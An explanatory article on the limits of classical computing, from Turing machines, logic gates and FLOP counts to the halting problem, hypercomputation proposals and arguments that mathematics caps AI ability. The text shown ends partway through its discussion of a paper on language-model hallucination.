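# Physical and theoretical limits of classical computing, and whether they constrain future AI hardware

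## What are a Turing machine, a chip and a limit on computing?

A computer is a physical device that carries out a mathematical procedure, so it has both mathematical and physical limits. Logicians proved in the 1930s, before anyone had built an electronic computer, that some problems have no step-by-step solution. Physicists and engineers study the limits of the device itself, which needs energy, time and space for every step. Both kinds of limit apply to classical computing, which uses bits that are each either 0 or 1, whereas quantum computers use superpositions. AI runs on classical chips, and its progress has depended heavily on having more and better ones, so it matters how far off the limits are and which kind people mean when they say AI will hit one.

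### The machine on paper

In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, the English mathematician Alan Turing (1936) compared a person doing sums on paper to a machine with a finite number of internal conditions, which textbooks now call states. A tape runs through the machine, and each square of the tape holds one symbol or nothing. The machine scans one square at a time. The square's contents and the machine's current state determine which symbol it writes, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next (perhaps the same one). A Turing machine consists of an unlimited tape and a finite table of rules for these steps.

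For example, a Turing machine can add 1 to a binary number by carrying, the way children learn to. The table below condenses a machine from *Turing Machine Examples* (2016), a Salisbury University course handout. The machine starts in the state "carry", on the rightmost digit.

| State | Symbol scanned | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carry | 1 | 0 | left | carry |
| carry | 0 | 1 | right | finish |
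| carry | blank | 1 | right | finish |
| finish | 0 or 1 | same symbol | right | finish |
| finish | blank | blank | left | stop |

If the tape starts with 1011, which is eleven in binary, the machine scans the last 1, changes it to 0 and moves left. It does the same to the next 1, then meets a 0 and changes it to 1. These three steps complete the sum, leaving 1100, which is twelve, on the tape. Three more steps bring the machine to the right-hand end, where it stops. If the tape starts with 111, the machine changes all three 1s to 0s and reaches the blank square to their left, where the third rule makes it write a 1, giving 1000.

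The machine manipulates marks that people read as arithmetic, and nothing in its table refers to numbers. *Addition on Turing Machines* (2013), a programmer's tutorial, notes that the plus sign in a similar machine is only a mark between two strings of other marks. The tutorial also describes two machines that add 2 and 3 in binary. One repeatedly moves 1 from the first number to the second until the first is zero, and needs 98 steps. The other uses a larger alphabet, in which a single symbol stands for a pair of digits, and needs six steps.

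So far every task needs its own table. Turing got round this by noticing that a table is itself a finite string of symbols, so it can go on a tape like any other string. He designed one machine, with one fixed table, that takes from its tape the description of any other machine and that machine's input, and then works out what the other machine would do. At each step it searches the written rules for the one that matches the other machine's current state and symbol, copies out the resulting situation, and starts again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) puts the result in one line:

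U(i, w) = Mᵢ(w)

Here Mᵢ is the i-th machine in a list of all Turing machines, w is the input, and U is the universal machine. In modern terms, the number i is a program. This is why a person with a new problem can buy new software and keep the same computer. Ordinary digital computers are universal in the same sense, except that, as the encyclopedia's entry *Computation in Physical Systems* explains, they have finite memory instead of Turing's infinite tape.

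The Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church put forward independently, is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following a definite procedure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), such a procedure must consist of finitely many exact instructions and reach its result in finitely many steps, and a person with pencil and paper must be able, at least in principle, to carry it out without insight or ingenuity.

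Because that notion is informal, most people treat the claim as a thesis and not a theorem, and the logician Emil Post complained at the time that Church had dressed up a "working hypothesis" as a definition. The evidence for it is strong all the same. In the 1930s several people wrote down quite different-looking definitions of what it means to be computable, and every one of them turned out to pick out exactly the same functions. (Whether any physical device could do more than a Turing machine is a separate, empirical question, and the claim that none can goes by the name of the physical Church–Turing thesis.)

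Turing's definition of computability leaves out physical limits that matter for hardware. It allows unlimited tape and time because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, he did not want a function to count as uncomputable merely because somebody ran out of paper. A function that would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply still counts as computable. The definition also treats the 98-step adder and the six-step adder as equally good, and it does not specify how long a step takes, how much space it needs or how much energy it uses.

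### The machine in silicon

In a real chip, the steps are events in transistors. A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. A voltage on one terminal determines whether current can flow between the other two. Nearly all chips today use CMOS, which pairs two types of transistor, one that conducts when the controlling voltage is high and one that conducts when it is low. High voltage stands for 1 and low voltage for 0.

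A few switches make a gate, a circuit whose output bit depends in a fixed way on its input bits. A NAND gate, for example, outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. Engineers build it from four transistors. Two of the first type are connected one after the other between the output and the ground, so both must conduct to pull the output down to 0. Two of the second type are connected side by side between the output and the power supply, so either one can pull the output up to 1. NAND gates alone are enough to build any circuit that turns bits into other bits, including everything in a processor.

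Multiplication shows how gates can do arithmetic. Long multiplication is easier in binary than in decimal, since every digit is 0 or 1. In binary, 5 times 3 is 101 times 11. The first row is 101, the second is 101 shifted one place to the left, or 1010, and their sum is 1111, which is 15. Each digit in those rows is 1 only if a digit of the first number and a digit of the second are both 1, which one AND gate can check. Circuits called full adders then sum the columns. A full adder takes three bits and outputs how many of them are 1, as a two-digit binary number.

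Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, explained how a full AI chip is built up from gates in a May 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, an investor in the company. He first described how to build a multiply-accumulate circuit, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total.

The circuits that do arithmetic hold very little data, so a chip needs memory beside them. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes the TPU, Google's AI chip, as basically a core for multiplying matrices attached to a stack of fast memory. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) describes the GPU, the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI, in nearly the same words, though a GPU has many smaller cores instead of a few large ones. Moving numbers between the memory and the cores takes time and energy in addition to what the arithmetic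 takes.

### Counting the work

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and AI chips specialise in multiplying matrices because a neural network does little else. Each layer of a network turns one list of numbers into another. For each output, the chip multiplies every input by its own stored number, called a weight, and adds up the products. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs therefore has a table of 100 million weights, with one multiplication and one addition for each. The network processes many input lists at once, so the inputs form a table too, and each layer passes its results to the next. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* treats a deep learning model as, in effect, a collection of matrix multiplications.

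The unit for counting this work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition of two numbers. The layer just described costs 200 million FLOP for each list that passes through it. People easily confuse FLOP, an amount of work, with FLOP per second, a speed. Course slides from Stanford CS149 (2024) connect them with a formula for the total computing that goes into training a model:

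computing = training time × number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice. For example, 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at 40 percent utilisation.

"Floating-point" refers to how the chip stores a number. As in scientific notation, some of the bits hold the significant digits, others hold the exponent, and one holds the sign. FP16, FP8 and FP4 are formats with 16, 8 and 4 bits. Precision drops quickly along that series. FP16 has 65,536 different bit patterns and FP4 has sixteen, which in its usual form stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. (Chips stretch this by giving each block of numbers a common scale factor.)

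AI developers accept such crude numbers because they allow much smaller circuits. Multiplying two n-digit numbers involves n × n pairs of digits, so halving the number of digits shrinks the multiplier to roughly a quarter of its area. The saving in a finished chip can be smaller. According to Podcast Digest's *Chip design from the bottom up*, a summary of Pope's lecture, Nvidia's B300 runs FP4 three times as fast as FP8, although multipliers a quarter of the size would suggest four times. A FLOP therefore represents a different amount of work in each format, and comparing two chips by their FLOPs means little unless the format is the same.

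Energy efficiency is the number of operations a chip performs per joule, or FLOP/J. A watt is one joule per second, so FLOP/J equals FLOP per second per watt. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second that draws 1,000 watts has a peak efficiency of 10¹² FLOP/J. If it draws the same power but reaches only 40 percent of its peak speed, as in the training run above, it achieves 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP/J.

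A processor that can run any program spends much of its energy fetching instructions and moving data, most of which a circuit that does only one job can skip. Slides from Stanford CS149 (2025) put a fixed-function chip's energy advantage at 100 to 1,000 times, though such a chip costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and nobody can reprogram it afterwards. In computability theory the specialised chip has no advantage, because a universal machine can already compute everything it can.

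### Three questions about any computation

"Can a computer do this?" may mean three different things.

A limit on computing may concern computability, which is whether any procedure exists that solves a problem. Suppose a laptop freezes, and its owner wonders whether the program is slow or stuck for good. A programmer can often tell, but Turing's work implies that no procedure gives the right answer for every program and every input, and a faster laptop does not change this. Such a procedure could have settled Fermat's last theorem, because someone could write a short program that searches for a counterexample and stops when it finds one, then use the procedure to check whether the program ever stops. *Computability and Complexity* recounts that mathematicians worked for over three centuries before Andrew Wiles proved the theorem, and with it that the program never stops.

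A limit on computing may also concern how many steps the best procedure takes, which is called complexity. The philosopher Christopher Mole (2025), in *Computational Complexity*, describes it as a count of the simple operations that a task requires. How the count grows with the size of the problem matters most. For example, a delivery driver may want the shortest round trip through a set of addresses. This is the travelling salesman problem, one of the standard examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*. It is computable, since one can try every route. With ten addresses there are 181,440 round trips. With twenty there are about 6 × 10¹⁶, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about two years. A computer a thousand times faster could manage only 22 addresses in the same time. Delivery companies use cleverer methods,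 many of which find a good route that may not be the shortest.

The remaining sense of "limit" is physical and concerns the energy, time and space that each step takes. A phone that edits a video gets warm and loses charge. A newer phone can do the same edit with the same number of operations and use less charge, because its transistors need less energy to switch. Engineers have made this kind of progress for decades. Physics does set a minimum for part of the energy used, the Landauer limit, which is the least heat that erasing a bit can release. How close today's chips are to this or any other physical minimum has to be measured and can't be worked out from theorems about Turing machines. Money matters too, because somebody has to pay for the factories that make the chips and the power stations that run them.

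Whether a procedure exists, how many steps it takes and how much energy it uses are largely independent questions. For the machine that adds 1, the table of rules shows that a procedure exists. The number of steps grows in proportion to the number of digits, which is about as few as a computation can take. The energy depends on whether the machine is a clerk with a pencil or a few dozen transistors, which the table doesn't specify. Anyone who argues that AI must stall because of "the limits of computation" has to say which of the three limits they mean and then show that AI is close to it. For AI hardware, the question is which of these limits, if any, would hold it back, and by when.

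## Does the Turing machine model restrict what hardware can be built?

The Turing machine model hardly restricts what hardware can be built. Turing's definition specifies which functions a step-by-step procedure can compute. Chip designers still choose how fast the steps run, how many happen at once, where the parts sit and how much energy they use, and the resulting hardware usually looks nothing like a tape. The model could restrict hardware only if no physical device can compute a function that a Turing machine can't, and whether that is true is a question about physics.

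### Parallel chips and finite memory

A Turing machine changes at most one square per step, whereas a GPU changes many bits in every clock cycle. *The Church-Turing Thesis: Logical Limit or Breachable Barrier?* (Copeland and Shagrir, 2019) illustrates the difference with the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each live or dead. The next state of a cell depends on its eight neighbours, and all the cells change at the same moment. A Turing machine cannot update all the cells at once, but it can compute the same function by going through them one at a time and writing the next grid on a fresh stretch of tape.

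An ordinary processor with enough memory can simulate a GPU with 10,000 cores in the same way, by doing each core's work in turn. This takes roughly 10,000 times as long, which matters a great deal for training neural networks but doesn't affect which functions the GPU can compute.

Cockshott, Mackenzie and Michaelson, in *Non-classical computing*, discuss two kinds of chip that depart further from the usual design. One has logic circuits that the customer can rewire after manufacture. The other is a grid of simple cells for simulating physical systems, with each region of the chip representing a region of the system. The three argue for such hardware on the grounds of speed, power consumption and market size, and don't expect it to compute anything that conventional chips can't.

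Chips that imitate neurons also compute nothing beyond what a Turing machine can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a neural network with finitely many units that only passes signals forward can compute exactly what a finite circuit of logic gates can. A finite network with loops is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. A network needs unlimited units or unlimited external memory to match a Turing machine.

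Every real computer has finite memory, and Borsten and Kim (2026) point out in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* that such a computer is only a finite automaton, however long it runs. A finite automaton cannot, for example, check whether the brackets match in strings of arbitrary length, because the number of open brackets it must track can grow without limit. This rarely matters in practice. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 1.4 × 10¹¹ bits, so the number of states it can be in has some 41 billion digits. Programmers treat it as a Turing machine and buy more memory when a job doesn't fit. Strictly speaking, though, the hardware is weaker than a Turing machine, and it runs out of memory long before it is constrained by any theorem about what a Turing machine can't do.

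### What the halting problem rules out

The best-known theorem of that kind concerns the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. (Most people credit it to Turing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the American logician Martin Davis, who formulated it in the early 1950s.)

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose someone has written a program H that takes the text of any program p and any input x, and always answers correctly whether p stops on x. They can then write a second program, D, which takes the text of a program p, uses H to find out what p does when its input is its own text, and does the opposite. If H answers "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs for ever", D stops. In symbols:

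D(p) stops exactly when H(p, p) = "runs for ever"

If we run D on its own text, so that p is D, then D(D) stops exactly when H(D, D) = "runs for ever". Whichever answer H gives about D(D) is wrong, so nobody can write a program like H.

The theorem rules out a single program that can tell correctly, for every program and every input, whether that program will stop. It allows a program that answers correctly for most everyday software and "don't know" for the rest. It also doesn't make any single case unknowable in principle, and a mathematician may well prove that a particular program stops.

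The halting problem is solvable in principle for a machine with finite memory. A machine with b bits has 2ᵇ states, so if it receives no further input and is still running after 2ᵇ steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. A second machine could therefore determine whether the first halts by simulating it and counting the steps. But 100 bits already allow about 10³⁰ states, and counting that many steps at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

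Other impossibilities follow from the halting problem, and Cockshott and colleagues list several that sound like ordinary engineering questions. No general method can tell whether one piece of software plagiarises another, whether a computer has enough memory for some instance of a problem, or how long a phone's battery will last under an arbitrary pattern of use. They concede that this hardly affects the everyday use of computers. Undecidability alone also doesn't establish a ceiling on AI. The consequence for hardware is narrow, in that making a chip faster or bigger won't let it solve the halting problem if it still computes only what a Turing machine can.

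### From clerks to machines

H and D are programs for Turing machines, so concluding that no device could solve the halting problem requires the further claim that no device can compute more than a Turing machine can. The Church–Turing thesis doesn't establish this, because it is about people, such as the clerks who were called "computers" in 1936. The agreement between the definitions of computability from the 1930s doesn't establish it either, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, all of them were attempts to define what a person can do by rote.

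The physical Church–Turing thesis is the claim about machines, and Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, separates a bold form from a modest one. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, word the modest form as "Every function computed by any physical computing system is Turing computable". Their bold form covers all finite physical systems, including those nobody would call computers, and holds that a universal Turing machine can simulate each of them to any desired accuracy. They add a "super-bold" form, on which some Turing machine could also answer every question about a system's behaviour, including questions about its entire future. This is a stronger claim because a Turing machine might be able to predict the planets' positions on any given date even if no procedure could determine whether the solar system is stable for ever.

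The bold form may be false because of quantum randomness. For example, a detector could record a 1 for each second in which some atom in a radioactive sample decays, and a 0 for each second in which none does. If quantum randomness is genuine and the record continues forever, the probability that any Turing machine could print the same sequence is zero. But nobody can use this detector to answer a question, because it takes no input. To exclude such cases, Piccinini counts a process as a computation only if people can use it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that means a user must be able to choose the input, read the output without error, repeat the run, and state the rule that connects input to output without referring to the process. Somebody must also be able to build the device, and it must not break down before it finishes. The modest thesis is about devices that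 meet these conditions, which are the only ones that matter for hardware.

### Gandy's theorem

Robin Gandy, who had been Turing's student, published the best-known argument for a modest thesis in 1980. It rests on four principles about machines that work in discrete steps without any randomness. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computation*, put them informally, roughly as follows:

1. **Form of description.** A machine has a set of possible states and a fixed rule that turns each state into the next.
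2. **Limitation of hierarchy.** Its parts may consist of smaller parts, and those of smaller ones still, but there is a limit to how complex this structure gets.
3. **Unique reassembly.** Each state is an assembly of basic parts of limited size, from a limited number of types, and the parts fit together in only one way.
4. **Local causation.** What becomes of any part in one step depends only on a limited neighbourhood around it.

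The fourth principle comes from two physical assumptions, that parts have a minimum size and that no signal travels faster than light. Together these limit how many parts can affect any given part within one step.

Gandy proved that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a machine obeying the four principles can. The proof covers machines with any number of parts working at once, even on the same stretch of memory. A digital chip obeys the principles because it contains a few types of gate, each gate's output depends on a few wires, and no transistor can be smaller than an atom. So no GPU, however many cores it has, can compute a function that a Turing machine can't.

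*Practical Intractability* (Nayebi, 2012) reports Gandy's finding that weakening his principles significantly, in almost any way, makes every function on the whole numbers calculable. But Gandy excluded analogue devices, and he acknowledged that Newtonian physics permits machines that violate the fourth principle, since it allows rigid rods of any length and messengers of any speed. Copeland and Shagrir add two more exceptions. One is a network of machines whose clocks drift apart in an uncomputable pattern, which would require a universe whose laws already contained something uncomputable. The other is a computer that exploits the bending of time near a black hole.

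### Proposals for hypercomputers

#### Accelerating machines

An accelerating machine is an ordinary Turing machine that does each step in half the time of the one before. If the first step takes one second, infinitely many steps take 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 seconds. To find out whether a program stops, the machine writes 0 on a reserved square and starts simulating the program. If the program ever stops, the machine changes the 0 to a 1, so after two seconds the square shows whether the program stops.

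Such a machine needs unlimited speed. Its 64th step would be too short for light to cross an atom. In a variant from 2001, each machine builds a smaller and faster copy of itself, so the machines must also shrink without limit. Davies, who invented this variant, acknowledged that the atomic and quantum nature of matter makes it physically impossible.

Potgieter (2011), in *Zeno machines and hypercomputation*, finds problems with accelerating machines even if one ignores physics. A program might keep switching the answer square between 0 and 1 for ever, and then the square has no definite content when the two seconds are up. Potgieter also shows that accelerating machines couldn't solve the halting problem for accelerating machines. The argument with H and D works for any class of machines, with or without tapes, that can take each other's descriptions as input and can stop when the answer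 is "runs for ever" and loop endlessly when the answer is "stops". So a more powerful kind of computer would have its own unsolvable halting problem.

#### Infinitely precise analogue networks

In 1994 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag described neural networks whose weights are exact real numbers. A real number has infinitely many digits, so a single weight could encode whether each program halts, with a 1 as its nth binary digit if the nth program halts and a 0 if it doesn't. A network that can read any digit of that weight solves the halting problem.

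The unlimited resource here is precision. If the weight were a voltage between 0 and 1, reading its hundredth binary digit would require distinguishing voltages less than 10⁻³⁰ volts apart. Critics including Davis have also objected that whoever set the weight would already need to know the uncomputable answers. AI hardware has moved towards lower precision, with formats such as FP4 in which a weight has sixteen possible values.

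Gandy suspected that every analogue scheme would fail in a similar way. In an unpublished 1993 manuscript, which Copeland and Shagrir quote at length, he considered a machine meant to answer only the first J questions of this type. For the halting problem, the machine would have to determine which of the first J programs eventually stop. Anyone who knows an upper limit on the longest running time among those that stop can do this with an ordinary computer. They can run all J programs for that long, and any still running will never stop. Gandy claimed that nobody could design an analogue machine that gets all J answers right without knowing such a limit beforehand.

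He meant this as a challenge and didn't think it could be proved without a narrow definition of "analogue machine". The physicist Tien Kieu responded by proposing a quantum device that would include the limit in its output, with a small chance of error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges Kieu's scheme unworkable because it needs infinite precision and gives the user no way to tell when it has reached the answer.

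#### Computers and black holes

The proposal that critics find hardest to dismiss uses general relativity. In a version by István Németi and colleagues, which Copeland and Shagrir describe, an ordinary computer stays on Earth and runs a program, and it sends a signal if the program ever stops. An observer flies into a huge, slowly rotating black hole. As the observer approaches the hole's outer edge, the computer runs faster and faster by the observer's clock, without limit. After a finite time on that clock, the computer has run for an infinite time, so an observer who has received no signal by then knows that the program never stops.

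Only some black holes would work. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) explains that a black hole without rotation or charge pulls everything to a central point and crushes it, but a slowly rotating one has a ring-shaped centre that the observer can avoid.

The computer on Earth needs unlimited time, and therefore unlimited memory and energy, and it must never break down. The black hole's gravity would also greatly increase the energy of the signal, which might destroy the observer. Copeland and Shagrir cite proposed solutions to the signalling and memory problems. Cockshott and colleagues object that, according to quantum theory, black holes don't last forever.

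In *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, Etesi and Németi argue that general relativity, taken by itself, permits computations that no Turing machine can perform. They don't argue that the actual universe permits them, and they note that if its future is finite, there won't be enough time to compute most Turing-computable functions either.

Borsten and Kim now have a more general objection, which comes from combining relativity with quantum theory. In the simplest case, without gravity, an observer can gain time on a computer by accelerating away and coming back to meet it, like the travelling twin who returns younger than the one at home. But an accelerating observer feels heat even in empty space, and stronger acceleration means more heat. Let τ be the time that passes for the observer, α the ratio of the computer's time to the observer's, and T the highest temperature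 the observer can survive. In units that set the constants of nature to 1,

ln α ≤ πTτ

so α is always finite. Borsten and Kim find similar bounds in several curved spacetimes and conclude that quantum effects rule out hypercomputation by this route, at least for observers with bodies. (They exclude observers who travel as pure information.) The bound would not trouble an engineer, however. In ordinary units, an observer who can survive only room temperature could still, as far as this formula goes, multiply the advantage by e about 10¹⁴ times over in every second.

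#### Is the question closed?

Davis was the most prominent sceptic. Nayebi groups his objections, and those of most other critics, into two arguments. The first is that a design containing an infinity cannot be built. The second is that a design that relies on a physical effect without explaining how to exploit it is not really a design. Cotogno (2003) reviewed the main approaches in *Hypercomputation and the Physical Church–Turing Thesis* and concluded that they all reduce to completing infinitely many steps, and that even this would not overcome uncomputability.

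Copeland and Shagrir consider the question open because it depends on unfinished physics. They know of "not a shred of evidence" that even the super-bold thesis is false in the actual universe, but they think it is premature to assert that any of the three forms is true.

The sceptics have the stronger case against particular machines, since every proposal so far needs something unlimited that nobody knows how to supply. But as Nayebi admits, their arguments address one design at a time, so they can't rule out a cleverer idea based on new physics. Who is right matters little for future hardware. If the modest thesis is true, no chip will ever solve the halting problem, but this doesn't stop chips from doing ordinary computations faster or with less energy. If it is false, some machine could do more than a Turing machine, and the model restricts hardware even less.

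### The extended thesis

The extended Church–Turing thesis, a relative of the original, does concern speed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a version that the computer scientist Andrew Yao gave in 2003. If some device can solve a problem of size n in time T(n), then a Turing machine can solve it in time T(n)ᵏ, where k is a fixed number that depends on the problem. Computer scientists call such a slowdown polynomial. With k = 2, a job that takes the device a million steps takes the Turing machine a trillion. That would be impractical, but the slowdown is mild compared with exponential growth, in which adding 1 to the problem size might double the work.

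Yao concluded that if the extended thesis is true, engineers who want more efficient computers need only, in principle, find better ways to implement present-day designs, because no radically different machine will turn an exponential problem into a manageable one. The thesis still leaves room for large improvements, such as a chip that does a fixed job for a thousandth of the energy or a GPU that does in a day what would take one processor decades, because it doesn't cover gains of that size.

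Quantum computers are the main challenge to the extended thesis. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that splits a number into its prime factors in polynomial time, far faster than the best known classical method. If no classical algorithm can do this in polynomial time, and large quantum computers are physically possible, then the extended thesis is false. Copeland and Shagrir report that some computer scientists doubt that the machine Shor's algorithm requires is physically reasonable, which is a separate question from how far engineers have got in building one. Borsten and Kim say it is widely conjectured that the extended thesis is false.

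Even a perfect quantum computer could not solve any problem that a Turing machine cannot. A classical machine can simulate it by keeping a list with one number for each combination of values its qubits, or quantum bits, could have, and updating the list at each step. For n qubits the list has 2ⁿ entries, so 50 qubits need about 10¹⁵ entries and 300 qubits need more than there are atoms in the observable universe. No real classical computer could hold a list that long, but a Turing machine has unlimited tape and time, so it eventually gets the same answer. A quantum computer therefore cannot solve the halting problem. It might factor in hours a number that would take all the classical computers on Earth longer than anyone could wait, but computability theory does not cover speed.

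## Do theorems about computation cap what AI can do?

Several writers have argued that mathematics keeps AI below human ability, whatever hardware it runs on. A theorem about all computers cannot show this by itself, because it may apply to people too. Each argument therefore needs a further premise about how minds work, where training data come from or how a particular kind of AI computes. The theorems are mostly sound, and critics have disputed these further premises.

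### Gödel's theorem and human mathematicians

The oldest of these arguments starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules so exact that a machine could print their theorems one after another. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For any consistent formal system F that covers basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a statement G about whole numbers that is true exactly when F does not prove G. If F proved G, it could also prove that it had done so. That amounts to proving the opposite of G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore F does not prove G, and G is true.

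The philosopher John Lucas in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose in books of 1989 and 1994, concluded that no machine can match a human mathematician. In outline:

1. Suppose some machine can print exactly the statements about numbers that a mathematician can prove, and let F be the corresponding formal system.
2. F is consistent, because the mathematician's reasoning is.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F does not prove G.
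4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. So the mathematician can prove something the machine cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

Penrose went on to suggest that the brain exploits an uncomputable physical process, in which case the physical Church–Turing thesis would be false.

Most logicians think the argument fails between steps 2 and 4. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to be a complete account of the mathematician's own reasoning, and nobody knows that their own reasoning is consistent. Even careful logicians can miss a contradiction. Gottlob Frege spent years building a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that it led to one. The philosopher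 Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that a mathematician might be a machine without being able to find out which one, and so would not know which G to examine.

A machine could find and repair its mistakes, as mathematicians do. Turing said in a 1947 lecture that theorems of this kind leave open how intelligent a machine could be if it sometimes makes mistakes.

### Brains as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, rest their case on the brain. Jobst Landgrebe founded an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher, and they hold that nobody will ever engineer a machine with the general intelligence of a crow, let alone a person. They compare the idea to a perpetual motion machine. Slightly condensed, their premises are:

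1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires technology at least as intelligent as a human being.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system, and the brain is a complex system.

They call something a complex system if, like the weather or a stock market, it takes in energy from outside, keeps changing its own parts and magnifies small disturbances. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, but they think we are limited by our mathematics, which cannot handle such systems. Their argument is therefore compatible with even the bold physical Church–Turing thesis, since a program that simulates a brain might exist even though nobody could ever find it.

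Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that this makes AGI impossible in practice with current techniques, but not logically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith foresaw the objection and answered that the necessary mathematics would be a bigger advance than the invention of calculus, and that no such advance is in sight.

Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right about the mathematics, premises 2 and 3 are doubtful. Chess programs beat every human player without containing a model of any player's brain. Landgrebe and Smith consider and reject other routes to AGI, but it is hard to prove that emulation is "the only way". "Emulate" is also ambiguous. A weather model stops matching the real atmosphere after a couple of weeks, because small errors in its starting data grow, but it still produces realistic weather. Uploading a particular person's mind might require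 accurately predicting that person's behavior, but an AI doesn't need to predict what any one person will do next to solve problems as well as people do.

The first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book, published a few months before ChatGPT's release, has a section headed "Why conversation machines are doomed to fail". The revised edition (2025) keeps the same core argument.

### Learning human behaviour from examples

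van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer an actual proof. They grant that human thought is a kind of computation and ask how hard it would be to learn it from data. Their imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, has perfect data and free use of any machine learning method, present or future. The data are pairs, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. From these she must find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that satisfies

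Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a new situation that takes up to n bits to describe, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those a person might show in s. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of blind guessing. If ten behaviours out of a thousand would be human-like, it is 1 percent. The margin ε(n) above that rate can be tiny and shrink as n grows, though no faster than one over some fixed power of n. Dr Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that no tractable method meets even this low standard, where "tractable" means that the running time grows only polynomially.

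They do this by linking her task to another problem, which they call Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies inputs with yes-or-no labels and promises that one of two things is true: either a short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to say which. A 2022 theorem by Shuichi Hirahara implies that this is intractable. But suppose Dr Ingenia had a tractable method. She could run it on the labelled inputs and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat guessing, the labels had a pattern, and if repeated attempts all failed, they almost certainly had none. She would have solved an intractable problem, so her method can't exist. (Like most results about intractability, this one assumes the unproved conjecture that problems in a large class called NP have no general polynomial-time solution.)

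Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys", which seem human-like only until someone tests them properly.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the gap in the proof. The argument starts with data from human behaviour, but when it applies Dr Ingenia's method to Perfect-vs-Chance, it allows data from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. That source could be built from a cryptographic hash function, which no known method can learn to reverse from examples. A method that worked on human behaviour but failed on hash functions could not be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so the proof does not rule it out.

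The same reasoning would show that no computer can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection that neural networks learned to classify well in 2012, or even to tell light pictures from dark ones. Photographs have a structure that a well-chosen network can exploit, and so does human behaviour. People mostly follow the rules when they play chess and a grammar when they write sentences. The theorem does establish that no efficient method learns everything, and as Guerzhoy points out, computer scientists have known since 1984 that some easily computed functions are not learnable.

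Guerzhoy doubts that the proof can be repaired by pointing out that people can carry out algorithms, perhaps including ones that scramble their input. People do such calculations on paper, and if the data include the paper, the learner has access to each step. If the data leave the paper out, the learner may well fail, but so would a person in the same position.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable. Their proof doesn't bear on the matter, because it uses no facts about people.

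### The work a language model does per token

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) count the operations a large language model performs. Nearly all such models are transformers, neural networks that read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. In every layer, a transformer compares each token with the others. For N tokens, each represented by d numbers, this takes about N² × d operations, whatever the text is about. Sikka and Sikka measured Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, and found that it performs 109,243,372,873 FLOP on any 17-token prompt, easy or hard.

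They argue that a model therefore cannot carry out a task that needs more steps than this, and that any correct answer it gives to such a task is luck. Their theorem is that a model "will unavoidably hallucinate" whenever a prompt of N tokens contains a task of size n, with n smaller than N, that takes on the order of n³ steps or more. They also apply the theorem to AI agents, and argue that one agent generally can't check another's work on such tasks because checking the work takes as many steps as doing it.

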